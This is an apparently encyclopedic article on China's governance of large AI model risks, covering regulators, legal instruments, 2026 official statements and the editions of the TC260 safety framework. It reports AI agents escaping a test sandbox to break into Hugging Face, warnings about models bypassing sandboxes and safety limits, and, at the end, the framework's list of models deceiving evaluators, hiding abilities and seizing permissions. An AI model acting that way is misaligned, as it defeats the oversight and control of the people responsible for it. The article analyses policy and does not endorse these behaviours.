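# Risk governance of large AI models in China

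## The terms, the government bodies and the kinds of rule

Risk governance (*fengxian zhili*) of large AI models in China is the joint work of state bodies, companies, research institutes and standards committees to find, grade, reduce and monitor the models' dangers while development continues. Most of this system dates from 2023 or later. In July 2023 seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Lawyers who advise foreign companies still start from these measures, as in Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026). In 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary catalogue of risks and remedies, and it released the third edition on 14 September 2026.

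These rules cover a large industry. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, counted more than 100 Chinese models with over a billion parameters by early 2024, more than a third of the world's releases. Yao also reported that registered generative AI services had nearly 249 million users.

### Terms

In Chinese policy language, a *large model* (*da moxing*) is a large general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) instead use the term generative AI, which AGORA's English text defines as models and related technologies that can generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The Measures apply to anyone in mainland China who offers the public a service that generates such content, regardless of the model's size or capability. They therefore cover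 a modest image generator on a public website but not a very powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

Several other terms come from the wider AI field. A *frontier model* is a model whose capabilities are at or near the highest available at the time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with limited human direction. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. A *risk threshold* is a level of capability or danger, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. The Framework sorts dangers into *inherent risks* in the technology, *application risks* from its use, and *derivative risks* to society, which include loss of control.

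Two more terms come from Chinese procedure. A *security assessment* is the set of tests and document checks that a provider carries out or undergoes to show that a service meets the rules. *Filing* (*bei'an*) is the registration of a public generative AI service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), after such an assessment.

Governance (*zhili*) is a broader term than supervision (*jianguan*). Supervision means that an authority inspects companies, demands documents, orders corrections and imposes penalties. Governance includes supervision and also what companies, universities and trade associations do for themselves or with the state's encouragement. The layout of the Interim Measures reflects this difference. Chapter II, on the "development and governance of technology", encourages work on algorithms and chips, supports cooperation on risk prevention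 among associations and institutes, and requires providers to train on lawfully sourced data. Inspections and penalties come in Chapter IV, where Article 19 requires a provider to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors. An official who promises better AI governance may therefore mean an industry code, a shared data platform or a new penalty.

The word *anquan* is harder to translate into English. It covers both protection from accidental harm (safety) and protection from deliberate harm (security), as the translator's note to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) explains. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated the title of a technical standard for testing the output of generative AI services as "Basic Safety Requirements". *Chinese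 AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work like that of the American and British AI safety institutes, uses "safety/security" for the same word in the title of the national standard that grew out of that technical standard. The tests look for bias, privacy violations and politically unacceptable content, a mixture that neither English word alone conveys.

### The government bodies

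The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks above all the bodies that follow. Article 91 of the Legislation Law lets ministries, commissions, State Council agencies with administrative functions and bodies designated by law make rules within their own remits (English text in China Daily, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Under this article, the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the economic planner, the Ministry of State Security and the market regulator can all make binding rules. The standards committee TC260 and the state institute CAICT can only advise, and their texts are not binding until a body with rule-making power adopts them.

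Article 4 of a draft regulation on internet information services briefly sets out how the regulators divide their work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) put the draft out for comment in July 2026 with its *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). The draft has no legal force yet, but it is a fair guide to how the bodies see their own jobs.

The CAC coordinates cybersecurity work nationally and enforces the rules on online content. It is listed first among the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures, runs the filing system and guides the work on the Framework. It also operates under a Communist Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which it uses for enforcement campaigns. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI that first targeted models that had no filing.

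The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has two roles that can conflict. As the telecommunications authority, it controls entry to the market, and under the July draft nobody could run an internet information service without its approval. It also promotes the industry. In January 2026, MIIT and seven other departments set out to bring three to five general-purpose large models into deep use in manufacturing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】工信部等八部門：推動3-5個通用大模型在製造業深度應用* (2026).

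The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for research policy and co-signed the Interim Measures. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, noted that the Measures leave the promotion of AI to this ministry, MIIT and the economic planner rather than to the CAC. MIIT has also begun to work on research ethics, which is close to this ministry's area. In August 2025, MIIT and other departments published draft measures on ethics review for AI, which build on China's general rules for ethics review in science.

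The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, also co-signed the Interim Measures. In October 2025, it and the CAC issued the guidelines on large models in government offices. Under these guidelines, departments should adopt only models with a filing for common tasks such as answering citizens' questions, and counties should in principle use the models of the government above them rather than build their own. The guidelines carry no fines, but a developer without a filing can expect to lose much of the public sector as a customer.

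The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, has a narrow formal role in this field. The July draft gives the state security organs the task of combating crimes against national security on the internet. Unlike the police, the ministry did not sign the Interim Measures and is not named in Article 16, which lists departments with duties to manage generative AI.

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) acts as the state's standardization authority and is responsible for national standards. Under the Standardization Law, as translated in AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), it can issue recommended national standards itself. For mandatory standards, the ministry responsible for the subject organises the drafting and technical review, SAMR vets the proposal and assigns a number, and the State Council approves the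 standard or authorises another body to do so.

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity Standardization (TC260) does much of the drafting. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the committee prepared the third edition of the Framework under CAC guidance, together with the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, a technical centre of the CAC, and other institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* put the number of participating organisations at 26. This close tie to the regulator gives the committee's advice some weight, but its formal task under the Standardization Law is only to draft and review.

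The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside MIIT. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it has carried out third-party AI evaluations since 2018 and manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings companies and universities together. CAICT's Fangsheng platform tests model outputs for problems such as gender bias, violent content and "anti-human inclinations". Companies probably take part largely because a high score helps them sell.

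### The instruments, by force

The Legislation Law sets the upper part of the ranking, with laws prevailing over administrative regulations and administrative regulations over departmental rules. The Standardization Law gives standards their force. Neither statute covers frameworks or policy opinions, so they rank at the bottom because they lack legal force, and their rank is a poor measure of their influence.

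| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect on a developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; prevails over everything below | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since its revision of October 2025 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, by an order of the premier | Binding; prevails over departmental measures | Internet Information Services Measures, in force since 2000 |
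| Departmental measures | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding, within the limits of higher law | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard | State Council, or a body that it authorises | Binding; nobody may provide a service that falls short | Labelling method for AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025 |
| Recommended standard | Standardization authority | Voluntary in form | Basic requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025 |
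| Technical framework | TC260 | Advice | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 |
| Policy opinion | State Council or ministries | Advice to companies; direction to officials | "AI + manufacturing" opinion, January 2026 |

A rule's rank depends on which body issued it, and its title is a poor guide. The Chinese word for "measures" (*banfa*) appears in the names of both the Interim Measures, which are departmental rules, and the Internet Information Services Measures, which CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) correctly calls an administrative regulation.

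A rule's rank limits what it can do. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department's rules may not add to anyone's obligations, reduce anyone's rights or enlarge the department's own powers unless a law or an act of the State Council provides grounds. The penalties in the Interim Measures reflect this limit. Article 21 refers the authorities to the Cybersecurity Law and other existing statutes for punishments. Where those statutes provide no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, criticise publicly and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

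The July 2026 draft would give some AI duties a firmer legal basis because it revises the administrative regulation of 2000. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) lists a new section on "intelligent information services" that covers labels, recommendation algorithms and the response to larger AI safety risks. The draft also includes a blacklist for serious offenders and a power to stop a service from registering new users. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News that raising such blacklisting to the level of an administrative regulation would help against operators who break the rules and reopen under a new company. Article 10 would make compliance with mandatory national standards a condition of providing an internet service. The draft remains a proposal. The comment period closed on 2 August, and later that month UDN's *陸修「互聯網管理辦法」人工智慧將納入管理*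 reported that the authorities had not announced its adoption or an effective date.

Recommended standards are not fully voluntary. The Standardization Law requires companies to announce which standards they follow, and a company bears civil liability if its services fall short of a standard it announced. A regulator can also assess a service against a recommended standard, in which case a provider that wants approval will treat the standard as compulsory.

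Policy opinions work through officials, who have to show progress towards the goals the opinions set. Opinions may also indicate how the authorities will apply the law. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) summarises a draft opinion on data rules for AI that the National Data Administration published in November 2026. The draft proposes that an AI company that has obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions may cite this as grounds for reduced liability or none. An opinion cannot change liability law, so the proposal's effect would depend on whether regulators and courts followed it.

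### How advice becomes a duty

According to OhmyNews, the Framework feeds into national standards, the standards into rules for each sector, and the sector rules into company practice. The labelling of AI-generated content broadly followed this course, though it started more modestly than the Framework and the steps were less orderly. In July 2023, Article 12 of the Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video, but left the method to earlier rules on synthetic media. In August 2023, TC260 published a practice guide on how to label, which had the same advisory rank as the Framework.

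The CAC issued the current labelling measures in March 2025. Providers must attach a visible label, such as a watermark stating that AI generated the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets the technical details. The measures and the standard both took effect on 1 September 2025, making compulsory the labelling methods that a committee had recommended two years earlier. Mondaq reports that the main Chinese AI platforms then published their labelling arrangements. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies began to check that they could read one another's hidden labels.

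Drafters can also drop content when they turn a document into a national standard. An early draft of TC260's document on testing generative AI services mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the first draft of the national standard based on that document left those risks out. When a danger appears in a framework or a preliminary draft, developers therefore do not yet have to test for it, and they may never have to.

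### Development and security

Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security". The word for security here is again *anquan*, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Officials have continued to pair the two goals. In March 2026 MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, said that the AI industry must coordinate development and security, according to UDN's *陸工信部長李樂成：堅持AI為人所用、為人服務、為人所控*. On 15 September 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the "equal emphasis" wording, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

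The formula of equal weight for development and security can justify both looser and stricter rules, so it gives little help in predicting the next change. It appeared in 2023 alongside a relaxation of the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum counts Article 3 among three pro-business provisions that the drafters added to the final text of the Interim Measures, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) found that text more tolerant of immature services than the April draft and better at balancing development with security. Three years later Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, cited the same formula on CCTV News in support of stricter entry, arguing that the approval requirement in the July 2026 draft would keep services with inadequate safeguards off the market.

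It does not specify what should happen when the two aims conflict, how much danger would justify delaying a model, or what evidence a regulator would need to stop one. Yao, secretary general of a governance research centre in Shanghai, proposes building security in from the design stage, varying the oversight at deployment and monitoring systems in operation. This is a sensible answer to when to look for risks, but it does not settle how much risk is too much.

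The formula also names no body to settle disputes between departments. The CAC is responsible for online content, while MIIT, the science ministry and the NDRC are responsible for the growth of the industry. Under Article 102 of the Legislation Law, departments' rules have equal authority. When a matter falls within the remit of several departments, they must write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation, which helps to explain why seven bodies signed the Interim Measures. If two departments' rules contradict each other, the State Council decides which applies.

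## What Chinese officials have said they mean by risk governance

No known founding statement by a Chinese leader links the risk governance of large models with coordinated research. Officials have discussed both in the same speech several times, though usually under separate headings. The best guide to what officials mean is therefore a series of speeches, articles and meeting summaries, most of them from 2026.

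### The phrase and its link to research

CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) gives the fullest definition, dividing risk governance into system governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response (系统治理-风险识别-风险评估-风险应对). CAICT wrote the report for companies and argued that risk governance has to extend to technical work, product development and deployment. Here the term means something close to ordinary corporate risk management, applied at every stage of an AI product's life.

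Among national sources, the closest use of "risk governance" is in a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), published on 19 July, two days after President Xi Jinping spoke on AI in Shanghai. The reporters wrote that China secures its safety baseline through risk governance (以风险治理筑牢安全底线), so that the technology does not escape control and harm people. Xinhua's commentaries on a leader's speech are a good guide to the official line, but this phrase is the reporters' own, not one they quote from Xi.

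Other official statements mention joint research mostly as a way to produce technology and get it used. On 16 October the State Council encouraged joint research and development (联合研发) to turn AI into useful products. It also asked for stronger study and assessment of risks (加强风险研判评估), according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. Premier Li Qiang made similar proposals on 3 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to UDN's *李強提AI治理「反對數位鐵幕」*, his first proposal, on spreading technology, included joint work on hard technical problems (联合攻关), and his second included preventing loss of control and abuse. Neither text contains a plan for laboratories to study dangerous behaviour together.

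Sun Dong, Hong Kong's secretary for innovation, technology and industry, came closer to pairing the two phrases. He told a forum at Wuzhen on 4 November that Hong Kong would promote joint innovation by industry, universities and research institutes (產、學、研協同創新) and do the risk governance of agents well (做好智能體的風險治理). HK01's *世界互聯網大會｜李強：反對築數字鐵幕* lists these as the first two of his three points. He was speaking about agents, and only about Hong Kong, which makes its own rules.

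Hong Kong also has a Working Group on Coordination of AI Risk Governance, which Chief Secretary Chan Kwok-ki first convened in November. The Hong Kong government's *AI risk working group convenes* (2026) lists seven actions for the group. Their subjects include AI-assisted crime, the protection of minors, liability for accidents caused by automated products, guidelines on agents and the effect of automation on jobs. None deals directly with how developers train frontier models, and officials who use the phrase "risk governance" may be referring to almost any consequence of AI.

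### The statements of 2026

The table lists the main national statements as the press reported them. Almost none had a deadline, and the only commitment for 2026 was about the spread of AI in factories.

| Speaker and date | Risk named | Remedy proposed | Body made responsible | Commitment with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Lecheng, industry minister, 5 March | None in particular | Human control; internationally agreed rules | MIIT, for the industrial programme | AI in manufacturing, "this year" |
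| Xi Jinping, 17 July | Inherent and derivative risks, loss of control, abuse | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response | None | None |
| Wang Lihong, CAC, 1 September | Models that leave test environments and attack live systems | Vigilance | None | None |
| Chen Yixin, state security minister, 13 September | Six, from political rumours to warfare | A prevention and control system, a supervision platform, AI laws | Departments jointly, under the Party | None |
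| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry, 15 September | Inherent and secondary risks, loss of control, misuse | Better laws, policies and norms | "Relevant authorities"; the UN for global rules | None |
| State Council meeting, 16 October | None in particular | Risk assessment; measures graded by industry | None | None |
| Li Qiang, premier, 3 November | Loss of control, abuse, cyberattacks, data poisoning, false output | International cooperation on digital security | None | None |

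Li Lecheng said in the "ministers' corridor", a press event at the annual session of the National People's Congress, that AI should be for people to use, serve people and stay under their control (为人所用、为人服务、为人所控). In UDN's account, most of his remarks concerned products: AI computers and phones, self-driving cars, robots, brain-computer interfaces, farm machinery and medical devices. He presented human control as a general principle attached to an industrial programme, so there is little basis for reading it as a warning about rogue systems.

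Xi Jinping made four proposals when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and its high-level meeting on global governance. One was headed 强化风险意识，确保安全可控 ("strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability"). He said AI must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). He also urged his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the English text of the speech in the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

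Xi's terms for AI risk came from the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee had published as advice. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, he asked the authorities to pay close attention to both intrinsic and derivative risks. The Chinese terms (内生 and 衍生) match two of the framework's three classes of risk. His separate warning against abuse and malicious use covers much of the third, application risks.

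On 9 October the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth led by advanced technology. They repeated three of the four items in Xi's speech, calling for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (The Business Times, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, 2026). VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* points out that the guidelines set a direction but leave agencies to write the standards, decide on enforcement and assign duties to companies.

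The most concrete warning of the year came from Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, who called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed-off test environments), get round safety limits and attack real production systems, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform from which developers download AI models. This intrusion very probably prompted Wang's warning, which closely matches the course of events. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

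Wang's reported remark offered no remedy beyond vigilance, but the CAC had already proposed some in May, when it, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents. The three bodies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They also wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has since begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

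Chen Yixin wrote at greater length about a different set of dangers. His article, in the CAC's magazine, called for faster work on a system to prevent and control AI security risks (人工智能安全风险防治体系). HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists his six risks in order, and loss of human control is not among them. The first is to political security, which he says hostile forces can threaten by producing rumours and deepfakes cheaply and in bulk. The second is cyberattacks, for which his examples are two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The others are espionage and data leaks, foreign monopolies on AI technology, laws that lag behind the technology, and warfare.

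To manage AI's risks, Chen called for firm Party leadership, closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, according to HK01 and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wanted more research into AI's development trends and the potential risks of new technologies. His statement comes closer than any other national statement to combining coordination with research on the dangers themselves, but the research would serve the state's monitoring, and there is no sign that companies would share its results.

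Guo Jiakun answered a question about American calls for slower AI development and China's own view of the risks. His reply, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), closely followed Xi's July speech. He said governments should calibrate regulation carefully and promptly strengthen safeguards against loss of control, and he cited the third edition of the Framework, published the day before, as evidence of progress. His statement matters more for its timing and foreign audience than for its account of the risks, which was Xi's.

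The autumn statements put more weight on the use of AI in the economy. The State Council meeting of 16 October, chaired by Li Qiang, heard a report on the "AI+" programme for bringing AI into every industry and asked for measures classified and graded by industry (因业分级分类施策). That implies stricter treatment in some sectors than in others, but the official summary does not rank them. At Wuzhen, Li also raised worries about ordinary life, saying that an algorithm built only for efficiency could trap workers inside the system. He listed model hallucinations (confident but false output) and poisoned training data among the threats to social stability and trust. According to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026), he also asked other countries to keep humans in control of intelligent machines.

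Sun Dong, a lower-ranking official, gave a firm date, saying that in 2027 Hong Kong would publish guidelines for the whole of society on managing AI agents safely. In Beijing, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission said in early November that China was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines, but The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* gives no date for them.

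### Where the agencies differ

Each agency tends to worry about the risks it is already responsible for preventing. The CAC is the most complicated case, since its officials now talk about AI agents escaping human control while its inspectors work on content and paperwork. On 30 April it announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase covered models without a filing, weak content filters, unsafe training data, data poisoning, missing labels, illegal uses of AI and poor security management of open-source models. The second covered AI output: false news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material, harm to minors and floods of low-quality text and video. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists the targets in full.

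In the campaign's first phase, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of content, according to figures from the regulator relayed by the Iranian news agency Mehr. It also closed more than 26,000 accounts and took nine open datasets offline. The CAC's own figures measure its activity, not how much harm the campaign prevented, and they have little to do with the sandbox escape that Wang described in September.

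The Ministry of State Security sees the danger as coming largely from abroad. Chen's examples include American models that find software flaws, foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to collect data, and Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. He would presumably want those users to stay on domestic services, where the CAC's filing rules apply.

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, including some related to large models and agents. A commerce ministry spokesman said that others could use the technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and that non-state or malicious groups could use them to endanger "the common security of humanity" (人类共同安全). The ministry took comments until 15 November but required exporters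 to register immediately. Lianhe Zaobao notes that the draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. This is an important gap because Chinese developers publish many of their models.

The industry ministry (MIIT) is more concerned with whether AI works properly. In July, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led project linked to MIIT was building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Both are practical concerns for a factory manager. They are also easier to test than whether an agent will try to break out of its environment, which may be part of why a ministry that wants AI adopted quickly focuses on them.

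Like Chen, Pan Gongsheng, governor of the People's Bank of China, described AI risk as coming from outside China. He warned on 3 December that AI companies in some countries depend heavily on risky debt and that their troubles could spread through the financial markets. He described the finances of Chinese developers as relatively healthy, according to Global Times' *China's central bank governor says the country's AI financing structure 'healthy'*.

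A single department may hold several of these concerns, but addressing them requires different people and tests. An inspector who checks whether a chatbot repeats banned political claims learns little about whether an agent would attack a server, and an export licence does not help a Chinese hospital whose model is unreliable. The officials did not rank the dangers in these statements, and Chen's call for closer coordination suggests he thought the departments were not working together well enough.

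### Three readings

Observers explain this language in three ways: as diplomacy, as an extension of political control, and as real concern about severe harm.

The timing of Guo's two statements on AI supports reading them as diplomacy. They came on 14 and 15 September, just after the heads of leading American AI companies had called for slower development. In the first he condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and in the second he presented China as a responsible participant with the UN at the centre. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* argues that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards. Xi's July speech also fits the diplomatic reading. He called on countries to oppose stretching "national security" to cover AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Li Qiang warned in November against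 a "digital iron curtain", and later that month foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning asked countries not to form closed blocs in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*.

Diplomacy is a good explanation for the foreign ministry's choice of words but a poor one for what other departments did. The agent guidelines are addressed to Chinese developers and came out in May, four months before the American appeals. The export proposal is even harder to explain as diplomacy. In September Chen complained that foreign governments restrict technology "in the name of national security", and a month later the commerce ministry justified its own restrictions on much the same ground. A government concerned only with its image as the champion of openness would not have given its critics that comparison.

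The rules that companies already follow provide plenty of evidence that risk governance includes political control. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, which puts serious breaches of "core socialist values" in the same category as mass data leaks. According to Mondaq, a provider must report either kind of incident to the authorities immediately if there are five cases within 24 hours, if more than 10,000 users are affected, or if the incident may harm society. Chen listed political security first among the risks and Party leadership first among the remedies. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, argues that the official idea of AI safety includes blocking politically sensitive information, which connects AI governance to censorship and surveillance.

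Much of this account is right, and it is probably the most useful of the three for a company that runs a chatbot in China today, but it covers less than its supporters suggest. The 2026 campaign also targeted apps that undress people in photographs, unlicensed financial and medical advice, and the impersonation of public figures, which many democratic governments want to stop too. Officials concerned only with censorship would have little reason to care whether a model can break out of a sandbox and attack a production system. The CAC could remove content long before anyone there spoke of loss of control, and it did not need the new language to keep doing so.

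The remaining explanation is that officials are really concerned about severe harm. One argument for it is that they used this language before the present quarrel with the American companies. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Both remarks come from a collection that MIRI assembled to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate. Given that purpose, and because some of the starkest quotations come from scientists who do not speak for the government, the collection is better evidence that the idea is familiar in Beijing than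 that it drives policy.

Later action is stronger evidence. Besides the agent guidelines and the planned mandatory standard, CAICT and companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba signed a voluntary pledge on agents on 4 November. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the signatories promised risk assessment, monitoring during operation and automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour. In the same month, The Business Times reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship. These changes followed the export proposal and other government signals, which the companies evidently took seriously, since companies rarely make a product less capable without a reason.

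There are two good replies. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told The Business Times that Beijing increasingly regards strong cyber capabilities as strategic assets. On that view, export controls keep a weapon in China, and they restrict who may obtain a dangerous model but not who may build one. The second reply is that China's best-known delay of AI products had mixed motives. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and CNA cites this as proof that officials will postpone deployment when governance has not caught up. The episode does prove that officials can do this, but many of the rules concerned content, so it supports the political reading at least as well.

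On balance, officials' statements and the actions that followed show real concern about one kind of severe harm, AI-assisted attacks on important computer systems, whether started by a person or by the model itself. There is less evidence that they fear a wider loss of control. They use the phrase often, and the agent guidelines give it some practical content, but in the reported statements no official names a capability at which a developer would have to stop. Gao Wen, an adviser who sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, came closest. He told a forum in Hong Kong in early December that "development is paramount" and that any restrictions should fall on systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired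 the session, cautioned that the companies building such a model might not know in advance when it would cross the limits set for it.

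## How risks are classified and graded

TC260 has published a new edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework classifies AI risks by origin and grades them by seriousness. The classes give developers a list of risks to look for. The grades are meant to show how much protection an application needs, so if China had an official rule on when a developer must stop, it would probably be there.

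### The editions of 2024, 2025 and 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into two classes, those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. The inherent risks concern models and algorithms, data, and the computing systems that support them. The application risks fall into four groups: cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. Loss of control is listed last in the ethics group, after discrimination and the upheaval of the "traditional social order". TC260 described it as a risk "in the future", in which an AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans.

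The remedies in that edition do not match such an alarming description. TC260 recommended addressing ethical risks by filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination, and by equipping AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls. Such a control might stop a faulty system in a power station, but it would do little about a model that had copied itself to another server. TC260's advice on weapons was more practical. It warned that AI could help non-experts design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training and to trace who uses their systems and for what.

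The first edition also included a proposal that would have covered some models based on their capabilities, regardless of where people used them. TC260 wanted developers to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in certain industries, and to protect them at every stage from design to maintenance. It gave no figure for the threshold.

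The second edition, released on 15 September 2025, added the class of derivative risks, drawing part of its content from the earlier group of ethical risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation among these risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to the first edition, but that text has only two. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, credits the second edition with adding loss of control, which was already in the 2024 edition.

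The second edition of the Framework gave loss of control more prominence. China Daily reported that TC260 had added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website. In his view, the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and the Framework now protected the long-term survival of humanity as well as national security and social stability. The edition also offered tools that developers could build, among which Geopolitechs mentions kill switches and the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version.

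Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second edition as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. They present the document as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, which is appropriate because no ministry has to enforce it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that TC260 acknowledges both ways AI might plausibly cause a catastrophe, by helping people build weapons of mass destruction and by escaping its makers' control. The paper also quotes TC260's call for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, which does not appear among the 2024 principles.

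By September 2026, the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) was reporting signs that AI is already accelerating itself, as models optimise their own learning and recursively improve. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. The framework's principle on loss of control now singles out agents and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same four items as in Xi's July speech. The first edition promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the third adds threats to human survival and development.

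In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis. He said that since late 2025 large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's actions in a virtual space can now affect the physical world. He described the yearly revisions as 小步快跑, roughly "small steps at a fast pace".

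| Edition | Classes of risk | Place of loss of control | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Inherent, application | A future risk, last in the ethics group | A proposal to grade AI systems, without levels |
| September 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | A derivative risk, and named in a governance principle | Five levels of risk |
| September 2026 | The same three | A derivative risk, with related behaviour also among the inherent and application risks | Five levels, with detailed rules to follow for each industry |

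### The three classes in version 3.0

Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. One is hallucination, which TC260 attributes to using limited data and statistics to imitate a complicated world. Another is "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 writes that a model may break rules, get round safeguards, and obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

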